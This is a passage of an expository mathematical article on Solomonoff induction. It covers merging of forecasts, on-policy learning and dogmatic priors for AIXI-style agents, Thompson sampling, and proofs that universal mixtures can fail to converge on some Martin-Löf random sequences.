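Both are universal because each dominates everything M dominates, with a constant one hundredth as large. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, prove a general version of this step for mixtures of environments. If the first bit is 1, M₁ gives another 1 a probability of at least 0.99, while M₂ gives it at most 0.01.

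The source never prints a 1 first, so no amount of data can correct either forecast. There is also no true value to compare them with, since μ(1|1) would be 0 divided by 0. On strings that start with a 0, both added measures are 0, so M₁ and M₂ both equal 0.01 · M and make the same forecasts as M from the second bit on. The added measures increase log loss only at the first bit, by ln 100, or about 4.6. Solomonoff's bound on the total squared error rises by half that.

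### How much of the future is covered

At any point in the sequence, many continuations are possible. M gives probabilities for all of them, but Solomonoff's theorem concerns only the next symbol. The literature on "merging of opinions" covers when two forecasters come to agree about more than the next symbol.

In *Algorithmic Randomness and the Weak Merging of Computable Probability Measures*, Huttegger, Walsh and Zaffora Blando (2026) distinguish two forms of merging and use the weaker one to characterise Martin-Löf randomness. *Weak merging*, studied by Kalai and Lehrer (1994), requires two forecasters to agree in the limit about the next symbol. Requiring agreement about any fixed number of upcoming symbols is equivalent, as Leike notes. *Strong merging*, which goes back to a theorem by Blackwell and Dubins (1962), requires the largest difference between their probabilities, taken over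 all events, including those about the infinite future, to tend to 0. M does not achieve strong merging for a coin with an incomputable bias.

Blackwell and Dubins proved that a forecaster merges strongly with the true source if it gives probability 0 only to events whose true probability is also 0. Dominance guarantees this condition, because the true probability of an event is at most 1/w times M's. Leike uses this to prove strong merging for M and every computable measure. If M is not normalised, we can treat the output stopping as one more event, and M's probability that the output will ever stop then also tends to 0.

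The proof uses the quotient μ(x)/M(x), which almost surely converges to a positive limit. After a long history x, the two forecasters' probabilities for a continuation y have the ratio

μ(y|x)/M(y|x) = [μ(xy)/M(xy)] / [μ(x)/M(x)].

Once the quotient has nearly settled, it will probably change very little, however long the sequence gets. The ratio between the probabilities M and μ give a continuation is then close to 1 for most continuations, weighted by their probability, whether they are ten bits long or a trillion. Any event is a collection of continuations, so M and μ give it nearly the same probability.

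Good forecasts of the next bit don't guarantee this. One example is the earlier forecaster of a fair coin, who gives a 1 at time t a probability of 1/2 + 1/(2√t). After a million tosses the error is only 0.0005 and still shrinking. But over the next trillion tosses the small errors add up, and the forecaster expects about a million more 1s than half a trillion. The true probability that the number of 1s exceeds half a trillion by at least 500,000 is about 16 per cent, while the forecaster gives this event a probability of about 84 per cent. However long the wait before forecasting, a sufficiently long horizon gives the same disagreement.

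Sterkenburg derives the convergence of next-symbol forecasts for Bayesian mixtures from the Blackwell–Dubins theorem, without calculating squared errors. This proof covers more of the future than Solomonoff's but gives no numerical bound on the errors. Agreement about the infinite future can take extremely long, as in the earlier example of M's probability that a run of zeros will ever end.

Sterkenburg also mentions a reading of the result that doesn't assume a true source. On this reading, someone whose beliefs are given by μ assigns probability 1 to the mixture's forecasts converging to their own. The claim is about what that person must expect, so it can hold even if μ is false. Sterkenburg does not pursue this reading, partly because it is harder to interpret for predictors that leak probability.

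Strong merging also limits errors on branches that the data have not yet ruled out. Suppose that M and μ now differ by at most 0.001 on every event. If the next bit has a true probability of 1/2 of being 1, then M's forecasts for what would follow that 1 are off by at most 0.004. In general, the limit is twice the largest difference between M and μ, divided by the branch's probability. For a branch of probability 1/1,000 the limit is 2, which is no restriction because two probabilities can never differ by more than 1. Once the data rule out a branch, later data cannot improve the forecasts on it.

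### Accurate forecasts without the true hypothesis

The weights in M may never single out the source that produced the data. The weight of a hypothesis ν after a history x is its initial weight multiplied by ν(x)/M(x). Two hypotheses that give the realised history the same probability therefore keep the same relative weights, however much they disagree about histories that did not occur.

Under one hypothesis, every bit comes from a fair coin toss. Under a rival hypothesis, the first bit also comes from a fair toss, and so do the later bits unless the first is a 1, in which case every later bit is also a 1. If the first bit is a 0, both hypotheses give the same probability to any history that is then observed. Later bits therefore can't favour either hypothesis, and if their initial weights were equal, they stay equal. This doesn't harm the forecasts, because after a 0 the two hypotheses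 agree about everything that can still happen.

The data may fail to single out the true hypothesis even when a rival gives a different forecast at every step. Suppose the source is a fair coin and the rival assigns probability 1/2 + 1/(t + 2) to a 1 on toss t. Its first forecast is 5/6, its second is 3/4, and its hundredth is about 0.51. Its expected extra log loss on toss t is −½ ln(1 − 4/(t + 2)²), and these terms sum to ½ ln 6, or about 0.90, over infinitely many tosses. An infinite sequence of tosses therefore multiplies the odds in favour of the fair coin by a geometric mean of only about 2.4, and in some runs the odds shift toward the rival.

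By contrast, the forecasts of the three coins with biases 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4 always differ by at least 1/4. The evidence against the two false coins grows without limit, so the true coin's weight tends to 1. Whether the data single out a hypothesis depends on whether its rivals keep making sufficiently different predictions about the history that occurs.

Leike shows that the weights converge almost surely, and that the true source's weight does not converge to 0. The probability that this weight ever drops to a hundredth of its starting value is at most 1/100, because M(x)/μ(x) would have to reach 100, and that ratio starts at no more than 1 and never increases on average.

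A method that selects a single hypothesis can also predict well without identifying the true one. The minimum description length principle selects the hypothesis that minimises its own description length plus the length of the data when encoded with its help. Leike reports that when the true source is among a countable list of candidates, the selected hypothesis's forecasts merge strongly with the truth, yet the selection can change infinitely often. This is tolerable for forecasting, though repeatedly changing models may take a lot of work, but it means the method can fail to settle on the law that generates the data.

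Guessing correctly requires even less than forecasting accurately. Leike gives the example of a coin that lands 1 with probability 1/3 and a forecaster who believes the probability is 1/4. Since 0 is more likely under either probability, the forecaster guesses 0 on every toss and does as well as anyone could, even without ever learning the coin's bias.

### Agents learn about what they do

Someone who only watches a sequence has no use for forecasts about histories that didn't occur, but an agent choosing between actions needs them to compare what it will do with what it could do instead.

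In reinforcement learning, an agent repeatedly chooses an action and then receives an observation and a reward, here between 0 and 1. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. Its value after a given history is the expected sum of future rewards, with later rewards discounted and the total rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. Hutter's AIXI is an idealised agent that follows a policy that maximises value under a universal mixture of environments.

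Under a fixed policy, the agent and environment together produce a random sequence of actions, observations and rewards. The mixture of environments, combined with the same policy, dominates the distribution of this sequence, because the policy contributes the same factor to both. The mixture's forecasts therefore merge strongly with the true probabilities along the agent's own history. A value is the average of a quantity between 0 and 1, so if two forecasts differ by at most 0.001 on every event, the values they imply also differ by at most 0.001. Leike uses this to prove that the agent's estimate of its own policy's value almost surely converges to the true value.

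Weak merging is enough if the agent looks ahead only a bounded distance. For example, if each reward counts for 99 per cent of the one before, rewards more than 459 steps ahead make up less than 1 per cent of the value. Agreement about a fixed number of steps is not enough for an agent that looks further and further ahead over time.

An agent learns on-policy when it learns the value of the policy it follows, and off-policy when it learns the value of a different policy. Some standard methods, such as Q-learning, can learn off-policy, but they typically rely on visiting every state many times. In the general setting that Leike studies, the whole history may matter, and the agent may never face the same situation twice. The convergence result doesn't extend to actions the agent never tries.

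### A prior that never washes out

Leike and Hutter show how bad this can get. They choose a computable policy π and construct an environment ν that behaves exactly like a given universal mixture ξ as long as the agent follows π. After the first departure from π, the reward is 0 for ever. They then form a new universal mixture,

ξ′ = ½ ν + (ε/2) ξ,

where ε is a small positive number. Along any history that π could produce, ν and ξ give the same probabilities. Their shares of the weight therefore stay at 1/(1 + ε) and ε/(1 + ε) for as long as the agent follows π.

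With ε = 0.01, the agent is always 99 per cent sure that it would never receive any reward again if it departed from π. Even if departing earned the maximum reward in the remaining 1 per cent of cases, its value would be at most 0.0099. The agent therefore keeps to π whenever it expects a value above 0.01 from following it.

Suppose π always presses button A, A always gives a reward of 0.02, and B would always give 1. If ε is small enough, the agent presses A forever. Its estimate of A's reward converges to the correct 0.02, but its belief about B never improves. Leike and Hutter call this a dogmatic prior, and write that "the bias of AIXI's prior is retained indefinitely".

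ξ′ predicts almost as well as ξ. On every history the agent sees, ξ′ equals 0.505 · ξ, so its forecasts are identical and its total log loss is only 0.68 higher. M₁ and M₂ were constructed the same way, but their disagreement was harmless because nobody needed to know what would follow a 1. Here the disagreement matters, because the agent never presses B as long as it expects a bad outcome from doing so.

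Changing the reference machine changes the error bounds for prediction by a constant. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI can have no such invariance. For any computable policy, we can choose a universal mixture that brings AIXI's initial value as close as we like to that policy's value in every environment.

An agent can stop exploring even without a dogmatic prior. Leike and Hutter present dogmatic priors as the result of unlucky or adversarial choices, but a result by Laurent Orseau, which Leike retells, applies to every universal mixture. In a certain environment, a safe action gives a reward of 1/2 each time, while exploring begins a stretch without reward that lasts for nearly all of the future the agent cares about. If the agent explored infinitely often, the true value at the times it explored would tend to 0, and by on-policy convergence so would its estimates. But the true environment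 keeps at least its initial weight w, and the safe action is worth 1/2 there, so the best policy's estimated value can never fall below w/2. The agent must therefore stop exploring at some point.

Suppose a second environment behaves identically up to that point but afterwards gives a reward of 1 for the neglected action. The agent has no evidence of the change and goes on collecting 1/2 forever. Orseau calls this the "good enough" effect. The agent's choice is still the best one by its own probabilities, because it expects further exploration to lose more reward than it gains. The agent does explore when it expects exploration to increase its total reward, but this doesn't guarantee good behaviour in every computable environment.

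### Forcing the agent to explore

One remedy is Thompson sampling, which dates from 1933. The agent draws an environment at random according to the current weights, follows the best policy for that environment for a while, and then draws again. Leike proves that in any environment on the agent's list, the expected gap between the value of Thompson sampling and the best achievable value tends to 0. The true environment keeps a positive weight, so the agent will eventually draw it and follow the best policy for it. With the dogmatic prior, the agent would then press B.

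If the true environment has a weight of 2^(-100) and pressing B is not the best action in any more likely environment, the agent needs about 10^30 draws on average before it presses B. Until then, it learns nothing about B. A predictor learns from every symbol, whether or not it expected it, so in Solomonoff's theorem the same weight adds only 34.7 to the bound on the total squared error.

Exploration can also be disastrous. Leike considers two environments in which the first action fixes the reward for ever. In one, action A gives a reward of 1 and action B gives 0, and in the other the rewards are swapped. Trying an action reveals which environment the agent is in, but the agent can't then go back, so no policy can be sure of doing well in both.

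The guarantee for Thompson sampling holds in this example only because it compares the agent with the best policy from its current history onwards. Once the agent is trapped, every policy earns 0, so the agent counts as optimal. To bound the reward lost since the beginning, Leike has to assume that the environment allows recovery from mistakes and that the agent's discounting of the future meets some conditions. The average loss per step then tends to 0.

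## Does convergence hold on every Martin-Löf random sequence?

Some universal semimeasures M do not converge on every Martin-Löf random sequence, though for many years researchers treated such convergence as a theorem. Martin-Löf randomness, which the Swedish logician Per Martin-Löf defined in 1966, gives an exact meaning to the idea that a sequence looks typical of its source. For these semimeasures, the exceptions to Solomonoff's theorem therefore include typical sequences as well as atypical ones, such as a fair coin landing 1 for ever.

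### What makes a sequence random

A statistical test rejects a hypothesis when the data have a feature that would be very improbable if the hypothesis were true. To test whether a coin is fair, for example, we could look at every third toss and reject at level n if the first n of these tosses are all 0. A fair coin fails at level n with probability 2^(-n). A sequence with a 0 at every third position fails at every level.

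Martin-Löf's definition covers every test that an algorithm can carry out. In the version in *Limits of Solomonoff Induction* (Saarinen, 2025), a test for μ is a series of sets U₁, U₂, … of infinite sequences, where Uₙ has μ-probability at most 2^(-n). An algorithm must be able to list finite strings such that Uₙ contains exactly the sequences that begin with one of them. The algorithm can therefore confirm that a sequence belongs to Uₙ after reading finitely many bits, but it may never be able to confirm that a sequence doesn't belong.

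A sequence fails the test if it belongs to every Uₙ, and it is Martin-Löf random for μ if it fails no test. A set of sequences that all fail the same test is an *effective null set*. Each test has a program, so there are only countably many tests, and the sequences that fail at least one of them together have probability 0. The random sequences obey the law of large numbers and the other standard laws of probability that an algorithm can check.

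In 1973, Levin gave an equivalent definition that uses M instead of tests. A sequence is random for μ if the ratio M(x)/μ(x) stays below some finite bound for all its prefixes x. This means M's total log loss never falls more than a constant below that of the true source.

Let Uₙ be the set of sequences on which the ratio exceeds 2^n at some point. The ratio starts at no more than 1 and never increases on average, so Uₙ has probability at most 2^(-n). An algorithm can confirm that the ratio has exceeded 2^n, because the approximations to M only rise and μ is computable. The sets Uₙ therefore form a test, and any sequence on which the ratio is unbounded fails it because it lies in every Uₙ.

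For the other direction, we take any test and define ρ(x) as the sum, over n = 1, 2, 3, …, of 2^n times the μ-probability that a sequence begins with x and belongs to U₂ₙ. The total is at most the sum of 2^n · 2^(-2n), which is 1, and ρ is a lower semicomputable semimeasure. If a sequence fails the test, then for each n, every long enough initial segment x of it has the property that all sequences beginning with x are in U₂ₙ, so ρ(x) is at least 2^n · μ(x). Since M dominates ρ, the ratio M(x)/μ(x) is also unbounded along the sequence.

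The choice of M does not affect which sequences are random, because any two universal semimeasures differ by at most a constant factor. Milovanov also cites a stronger form of the result, in which the ratio always tends to infinity on a non-random sequence. On a random sequence the ratio stays bounded, but a bounded quantity can still oscillate forever.

### A mistaken theorem

There were good reasons to expect convergence on every random sequence. Huttegger and colleagues describe a tradition of proving effective versions of classical almost-sure theorems, which identify random sequences on which the theorems hold. Solomonoff's theorem seemed a particularly good candidate because M can be used to define which sequences are random. *On Martin-Löf Convergence of Solomonoff's Mixture* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2013) reports one conjecture that M converges on the random sequences and no others.

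Ming Li and Paul Vitányi stated a theorem of this kind in the 1997 edition of their standard textbook on Kolmogorov complexity, and again in their later paper *Minimum Description Length Induction, Bayesianism, and Kolmogorov Complexity*. They claimed that the ratio of M's forecasts to the true ones tends to 1 with probability 1, which is correct for the symbols that actually occur. They also claimed that this happens on precisely the random sequences.

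Hutter (2003), in *An Open Problem Regarding the Convergence of Universal A Priori Probability*, pointed out a gap in the proof. The proof assumed that M(x)/μ(x) has a limit along any sequence where it is bounded. If the limit exists, the rest of the argument works as in Gács's proof for ratios. But the standard theorem about such ratios gives a limit only with probability 1, and nobody had proved that one exists on every Martin-Löf random sequence. Hutter called the question open and offered a 128-euro prize for a solution.

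Hutter also doubted the converse, that convergence happens only on random sequences. The converse fails for a simple source in which bit t is 1 with probability 1/(t + 1), whatever the earlier bits are. The first n bits are all 0 with probability 1/(n + 1), so the infinite sequence of 0s has probability 0. Since that sequence is also computable, it isn't random for this source. Yet both M and the source give the next 0 a probability that tends to 1, so the ratio of their forecasts also tends to 1. Hutter and Muchnik state that every universal semimeasure has counterexamples of this kind.

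In another 2003 paper, Hutter showed that dominance alone cannot settle the original question. The paper replaces M with a mixture ξ of a smaller class of sources, both in the definition of randomness and in the forecasts. One class contains two coins, which land 1 with probability 1/4 and 1/2. We can build a sequence by adding a 0 whenever the fair coin gives the string so far a higher probability than the biased coin does, and a 1 otherwise. The two coins' probabilities for the string then never differ by more than a factor of 2. If the coins have equal weights, ξ(x)/μ(x) never exceeds 1.5 for either coin, so the sequence is random for both by this definition.

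The mixture's forecasts converge to neither 1/4 nor 1/2, because they always stay between 0.35 and 0.42. If the class contains every coin with a rational bias, Hutter proves that the mixture converges on all sequences that are random in this sense. Both mixtures dominate every source in their class, but only the second converges on all such sequences, so a proof for M would have to use some further property of the lower semicomputable semimeasures.

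### Where the obvious proof breaks

The most direct way to prove the conjecture would be to turn Solomonoff's bound into a test. Let S be the total squared error along a sequence, let B be the theorem's bound on its average, and let Uₙ be the set of sequences with S above 2^n · B. By Markov's inequality, Uₙ has probability at most 2^(-n), which is as small as a test requires. Any sequence with infinite total error belongs to every Uₙ, so if these sets formed a test, M would converge on every random sequence.

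When the predictor's forecasts are computable, the sets of sequences whose total squared error exceeds 2^n · B do form a Martin-Löf test, because an algorithm can add up the squared errors on each string and list the string as soon as the sum passes that threshold. For this case, Hutter and Muchnik show that the total error on any one sequence is at most the bound on its average, multiplied by the largest value that M(x)/μ(x) reaches and by a constant that depends on the lengths of the programs involved.

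This approach does not work for M's forecasts, because each is a quotient of two numbers that an algorithm can only approximate from below. Suppose the source is a fair coin. At some stage of the computation, the approximations to M(x) and M(x1) are 0.010 and 0.008, which suggests a forecast of 0.8 and an error of 0.3. Much later, the approximation to M(x) rises to 0.016, so the forecast becomes 0.5 and the error disappears. An algorithm that has already put x on its list can't remove it. It can't wait for the final values either, because it cannot determine when it has reached them. Sterkenburg proves that the forecasts are not semicomputable, so no algorithm can approach them all from one side.

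The sequences with an infinite total error therefore have probability 0, but they may not form an effective null set. As Milovanov notes, some of them may therefore be Martin-Löf random.

A theorem Vovk proved in 1987 comes close to the conjecture but falls short for the same reason. Under this theorem, if a sequence is random for two computable measures P and Q, their forecasts along it converge to each other. In Milovanov's proof, a third measure R always forecasts the average of what P and Q forecast. R is computable, so M dominates it. Because the sequence is random for both P and Q, M(x) is at most a constant times P(x) and at most a constant times Q(x) for every prefix x of the sequence. R(x)² is therefore at most a constant C times P(x) · Q(x).

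Let p and q be the two forecasts for the bit that actually comes next. That bit multiplies R(x)²/(P(x)Q(x)) by

((p + q)/2)² / (pq) = 1 + (p − q)²/(4pq),

which is at least 1 + (p − q)²/4. The product of all these factors never exceeds C, so the sum of the squared differences must be finite.

The proof fails at its first step if M replaces Q. R would then average μ's forecasts with M's, and an algorithm could approximate R only at an unknown rate. M need not dominate such a measure. If the substitution worked, it would prove the conjecture, since every sequence is trivially random for M.

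### A random number that an algorithm can approach from below

Hutter and Muchnik showed in *Universal Convergence of Semimeasures on Individual Random Sequences* (2004) that the conjecture is false for at least some universal semimeasures. Milovanov gives a short version of their argument that uses Chaitin's halting probability Ω.

An infinite sequence of bits can be read as the binary digits of a number between 0 and 1, so tossing a fair coin for each digit chooses a number uniformly at random. The digits of Ω are Martin-Löf random for the fair coin, yet an algorithm can approach Ω from below by running all programs in parallel and adding up the probabilities of those that have halted so far.

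Let Q(x) be the probability that a uniformly chosen number has digits beginning with x and is also less than Ω. Used as a predictor, Q conditions on the number being below Ω. Suppose the digits so far match those of Ω. Whenever the next digit of Ω is 0, a 1 in that position would make the number at least as large as Ω, so Q gives the digit 0 a probability of 1, while the fair coin gives it 1/2.

Although no algorithm can compute the digits of Ω, Q is lower semicomputable because the interval below the current approximation to Ω can only grow. Every universal mixture therefore includes Q. If Q's weight is close enough to 1, the mixture's forecasts at many of the 0s remain bad. The other components can't offset this because Ω is random, so their combined probability for its first n digits is at most a constant times 2^(-n).

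That constant determines how close to 1 the weight has to be. Hutter and Muchnik's original proof replaces Ω with a sequence for which the constant is 1.

### The sequence α

Start with any universal semimeasure M, and choose the bits of α one at a time:

αₙ = 0 if M(α₁…αₙ₋₁0) ≤ 2^(-n), and αₙ = 1 otherwise.

For example, if M(0) is 0.4, the first bit is 0, because 0.4 is below 1/2. If M(00) is 0.3, which is above 1/4, the second bit is 1. M(01) is at most 0.1, because M(00) and M(01) add up to at most M(0).

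M never gives an initial segment of α more probability than the fair coin does. If the nth bit is 0, the definition of α guarantees this. If the nth bit is 1, M gave more than 2^(-n) to the branch ending in 0. M gave the first n-1 bits at most 2^(-(n-1)), which is twice 2^(-n), so less than 2^(-n) is left for the branch ending in 1. The ratio of M to the fair coin therefore never exceeds 1 along α, so α is Martin-Löf random for the fair coin.

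The adversarial sequence from Putnam's argument is random for a similar reason, since M gives each of its bits a probability of at most 1/2. But α is much easier to approximate than that sequence because it depends on the values of M rather than on its forecasts. The approximations to M only rise, whereas the approximations to its forecasts can rise or fall.

Applying the definition of α to the approximations of M available after t steps of computation gives a sequence α^t. As t grows, M's approximate value for some branch may rise above its threshold, which changes a 0 to a 1. Later bits may then change in either direction, but the first bit that differs always goes from 0 to 1. If binary sequences are drawn as paths down a tree, with 0 to the left and 1 to the right, α^t only moves right. Each initial segment changes finitely often and then stays fixed, though no algorithm can tell when.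 Lattimore and Hutter note that an algorithm with access to the halting sequence could compute α.

### A semimeasure to the left of α

Hutter and Muchnik define ν(x) as the probability that a sequence of fair coin tosses begins with x and lies to the left of α. If x branches off to the left of α, ν(x) equals the fair-coin probability of x, which is 2^(-n) for a string of length n. If x branches off to the right, ν(x) is 0. As α^t moves right, the region to its left grows, so ν is lower semicomputable.

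Lattimore and Hutter illustrate an early stage of the construction, when the approximation to α begins 101. The five three-bit strings to its left, 000 to 100, each get probability 1/8. Only 100 begins with 1, so after a first 1, ν assigns probability 1 to the next bit being 0.

In general, ν's forecast of αₙ depends on the number s = 0.αₙαₙ₊₁… in binary. A fraction s of the continuations of the history before αₙ lies to the left of α, so ν gives that history probability s · 2^(-(n-1)). If αₙ is 0, every continuation that starts with a 1 lies to the right of α, so ν forecasts a 0 with probability 1. If αₙ is 1, ν forecasts a 1 with probability only 1 − 1/(2s), which is always below 1/2.

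ν is not universal, since it gives probability 0 to everything on the right of α. Hutter and Muchnik therefore mix it with M:

M′(x) = (8/9) ν(x) + (1/9) M(x).

M′ is universal too, because it contains a fixed share of M.

At a place where α continues with 01, s is at least 1/4, so ν gives the history at least a quarter of the probability that the fair coin gives it. M gives the history no more probability than the fair coin does, and so at most four times as much as ν. M′ gives ν weight 8/9 and M weight 1/9, so M contributes at most half as much as ν to the history's probability under M′. Since ν gives probability 1 to the next bit being 0, M′ gives it at least 2/3 even if M gives it none, whereas the true probability is 1/2.

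The 1 after the 0 matters because if α continued with a long run of 0s instead, s would be close to 0, and M's share could outweigh ν's. The exact weights matter less, since any weight below 1/5 for M makes M′ give the 0 a probability above 1/2 at all these places.

Random sequences contain every pair of bits equally often in the long run, as Lattimore and Hutter recall in their proof, so the next two bits of α are 01 at about a quarter of its positions. The error of M′ is at least 1/6 at each of these positions, so its squared errors average at least 1/144 per bit, for a total of roughly 6,900 over a million bits. For a 100-bit source, the theorem's bound on the expected total is only about 35.

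Despite these errors, the total log loss of M′ on α never differs from the fair coin's by more than a constant. M′ has a smaller loss on the 0s because it gives them too much probability, but a larger loss on the 1s offsets this. The same thing happened in the example where two predictors had almost equal losses but always disagreed, except that here the sequence is random for one of the predictors.

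The construction also shows what was wrong with the textbook proof. After n bits of α, the ratio of ν to the fair coin is the number whose binary digits are the remaining bits of α. This ratio is below 1/2 whenever the next bit is 0 and above 1/2 whenever the next bit is 1, so it has no limit. The ratio of M′ to the fair coin is bounded but has no limit either, because if it had one, the forecasts would converge on α, and they do not.

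### A smaller admixture, but no way to tell which predictor fails

The weight on ν does not have to be as large as 8/9. In their later paper, Hutter and Muchnik give a second proof, which shows that an arbitrarily small admixture can be enough.

This proof uses a different semimeasure q. For a string of even length, q equals the fair coin's probability if the string is an initial segment of some approximation α^t, and 0 otherwise. For a string of odd length, q is the sum of its values for the two one-bit extensions. An algorithm can approximate q from below by computing the approximations α^t in turn and recording their initial segments.

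At even lengths, the ratio of q to the fair coin along α is always 1. When a prefix of α of odd length is followed by a 0, the approximations never passed through the branch with the 1, because they would have had to move left to get back. Only the extension by 0 counts toward q, so the ratio at that odd length is 1/2. The ratio therefore jumps from 1/2 to 1 at every 0 in an even-numbered position, which is about a quarter of all positions.

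Suppose M converges on α. The ratio of M's probability to the fair coin's stays between a positive constant and 1, and each new bit multiplies it by a factor that approaches 1, so the changes in the ratio approach zero. If we add q with a weight of one millionth and rescale, the new predictor's ratio keeps jumping by about half a millionth. Because these jumps don't approach zero, the new predictor's forecasts can't converge to 1/2.

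At least one of the two predictors, M or the new mixture, must therefore fail on α, but the proof doesn't show which. M's ratio might already oscillate along α, and adding q could conceivably cancel that oscillation. The errors this proof guarantees are also much smaller than those in the first proof. With a weight of one millionth, the new predictor's forecasts are sure to miss by only about one part in four million, though they do so infinitely often.

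Neither proof rules out a universal semimeasure that converges on every random sequence. Lattimore and Hutter later proved that no universal mixture does, although some non-universal predictors do.

Saarinen extends both proofs from a fair coin to any computable source whose next-bit probabilities always stay between some ε > 0 and 1 − ε, such as a coin that lands 1 with probability 0.9 or a source that repeats its last bit with probability 0.9. The construction is the same as before, except that each bit is 0 when M gives the extended string no more probability than the source does. Some condition on the source is necessary, because a source that always prints the same computable sequence has only one random sequence, and every universal semimeasure converges on it.

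### Why Solomonoff's theorem still holds

Solomonoff's theorem applies to M′ as it does to every other universal semimeasure. Mixing in ν raises the bound on the expected total squared error by at most ½ ln 9, or about 1.1.

The errors on α don't violate this bound, because a fair coin produces α with probability 0. The coin's tosses match the first n bits of α with probability 2^(-n), so M′ makes on average 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 2 forecasts before the tosses first differ from α.

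Adding ν makes convergence fail on at most one sequence where M would have converged, because ν can't make the forecasts worse after the tosses first depart from that sequence. If they branch off to the right, ν drops to 0, and from then on M′ makes the same forecasts as M. If they branch off to the left, ν becomes identical to the fair coin, so M′ averages M's forecasts with the correct ones and is never further off than M.

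That sequence, α, is still random because a test can reject it only if an algorithm can list ever smaller regions that contain it. An algorithm can follow α^t as it moves to the right, but it cannot confirm which bits are final, and the regions it lists along the way use up the small total probability that a test allows.

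## Do all universal mixtures fail, and which predictors do not?

The predictor M′ fails on α because ν makes up eight ninths of it, but choosing better weights can't solve the problem. Lattimore and Hutter proved in 2013 that for every universal mixture M, there is a sequence that is Martin-Löf random for the fair coin and on which M's forecasts do not converge to 1/2. That sequence is the α built from M, as in the previous section.

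*A generalized characterization of algorithmic probability* (2015) explains that Solomonoff's coin-tossing construction always gives a universal mixture, so the theorem covers it too. Lattimore and Hutter remark that if some mixture had converged on every random sequence, this might have been a reason to prefer it to the others.

### A leak at every 0

Lattimore and Hutter give an easy proof that M's forecasts for 0 and 1 can't both converge to 1/2 along α. It uses a semimeasure κ that equals M on strings whose 1s are all allowed by the definition of α, and is 0 on all other strings. A 1 at position n is allowed if M assigns more than 2^(-n) to the string formed by the preceding bits followed by 0. An algorithm can approximate κ from below, because the approximations to M only rise and eventually exceed 2^(-n) whenever M does. The mixture therefore contains κ with some positive weight w.

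Every 1 in α meets the condition, so κ equals M along the whole of α, and Bayes's rule never changes κ's weight w. Suppose the next bit of α is a 0. Then κ gives a 1 no probability and gives a 0 the same probability as M does, so the sum of κ's two forecasts falls short of 1 by at least M's forecast for a 1. The forecasts of every other semimeasure in the mixture add up to at most 1, so the sum of M's own forecasts falls short of 1 by at least w times its forecast for a 1.

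That forecast can't become negligible. The fair coin is also in the mixture, with some weight v. M never gives α more probability than the coin does, so the coin's weight never drops below v, and M's forecast for a 1 is at least v/2. If w and v are both 1 per cent, M's forecasts for 0 and 1 add up to at most 0.99995 at every 0 in α. There are infinitely many 0s, so the two forecasts can't both converge to 1/2.

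Normalising M removes the leak, but its forecasts along α still don't converge to 1/2. M already gives α at least 1 per cent of the fair coin's probability. About half the bits of α are 0s, and normalisation raises the forecast at each of them by a factor of at least 1/0.99995. After a million bits, normalised M therefore gives α at least about 700 million times the fair coin's probability, and this factor keeps growing exponentially. Forecasts that converged to 1/2 could not produce such growth. Normalised M fails to converge here because it predicts the bits of α better than the true source does.

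### The bit that comes next

The easy proof leaves open the possibility that unnormalised M's forecast for the bit that occurs converges to 1/2, and only its forecast for the other bit fails to. Lattimore and Hutter rule this out with a much harder proof. They assume that the forecasts for the bits of α converge to 1/2 and derive a way to compress α, which is impossible because α is random.

The proof uses ν again, the fair coin's probability to the left of α. At every 1 in α, ν's forecast for a 1 is below 1/2, and at the last 1 before a 0 it is below 1/3. Subtracting half of ν's share from M leaves M̄, which is still a universal mixture up to scale because it contains the other half. Since M's forecasts approach 1/2 and the removed part's forecasts were too low, M̄'s forecasts must be too high. At the last 1 of each run of 1s, M̄'s forecast eventually exceeds 1/2 by a fixed margin.

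Along α, the ratio of M̄'s probability to the fair coin's always stays between a positive constant and 1, and it jumps by at least a fixed factor at the last 1 of each run. Lattimore and Hutter show that, for some level c, the ratio crosses c at exactly that 1 in a positive fraction of the runs. An algorithm can confirm the crossing because the approximations to M̄ only rise. The crossing means that the run is over and the next bit is a 0.

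To compress α, we first make a copy in which the 0 after each of these runs becomes a 1. The original is still recoverable. On reading a 1 in the copy, the algorithm starts two searches:

- One stops if M gives the branch ending in 0 more than 2^(-n), which means that α has a 1 there.
- The other stops if the ratio has passed c at the end of a run, which means that α has a 0 there.

Only one of the searches stops, apart from rare exceptions that take a negligible amount of extra information to mark.

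The copy has more 1s than 0s, which makes it compressible. A run of 1s ends at about a quarter of all positions. If the method worked for a fifth of the runs, 55 per cent of the copy would be 1s, and a million bits of it could be compressed by about 7,000 bits. But no program can shorten the initial segments of a random sequence by more than a constant number of bits, so M's forecasts cannot have converged.

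Saarinen extends the easy proof to the same class of computable sources, those whose next-bit probabilities stay a fixed distance away from 0 and 1. This condition ensures that α contains infinitely many 0s. It also keeps M's forecast for a 1 above a positive constant, so that κ keeps leaking. The condition excludes, for example, a source that writes down every toss of a fair coin twice, because the second copy has probability 1. Saarinen states the conclusion for every universal semimeasure, but the proof splits M into weighted components and so applies only to mixtures. Saarinen did not manage to extend the harder proof, so it remains open whether every mixture also fails on the bits that occur when the source is not a fair coin.

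### Sequences on which every M converges

M does converge on sequences that pass a stricter set of tests. A sequence is *2-random* for μ if it passes every Martin-Löf test that an algorithm with access to the halting sequence could carry out. There are only countably many such tests, so a source produces a 2-random sequence with probability 1. Lattimore and Hutter credit Kenshi Miyabe with proving in 2011 that every universal semimeasure converges on every 2-random sequence for the fair coin.

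The obvious proof failed for ordinary random sequences because no algorithm can tell when the approximations to M have stopped rising. An algorithm given the halting sequence can tell, so it can calculate M's forecasts to any precision. The sets of sequences with large total error therefore form a test. A 2-random sequence passes this test, so its total squared error is finite. The argument works for any computable source.

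An algorithm with the same access to the halting sequence can compute α, and can then reject it by checking whether the data match its first n bits, which fair coin flips do with probability 2^(-n). Lattimore and Hutter ask what happens on classes of sequences between the Martin-Löf random and the 2-random ones, such as the weakly 2-random sequences. These pass all tests whose probabilities tend to 0, even if no algorithm can compute how fast.

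M can converge on a sequence that isn't random for the source, as in the previous section's example. Lattimore and Hutter give another example, in which the source is a fair coin. They draw the sequence from a second source, which gives a 1 at time t the probability 1/2 + 1/(2√t), as the forecaster in an earlier section did. On almost every sequence from this second source, every universal semimeasure converges to the source's forecasts. Those forecasts converge to 1/2, so every universal semimeasure also converges to the fair coin's forecasts. Yet the sequence is almost surely not random for the fair coin. After a million tosses, the expected number of 1s is about 1,000 more than half a million, which is two standard deviations for a fair coin. The expected surplus stays at about two standard deviations as the sequence gets longer.

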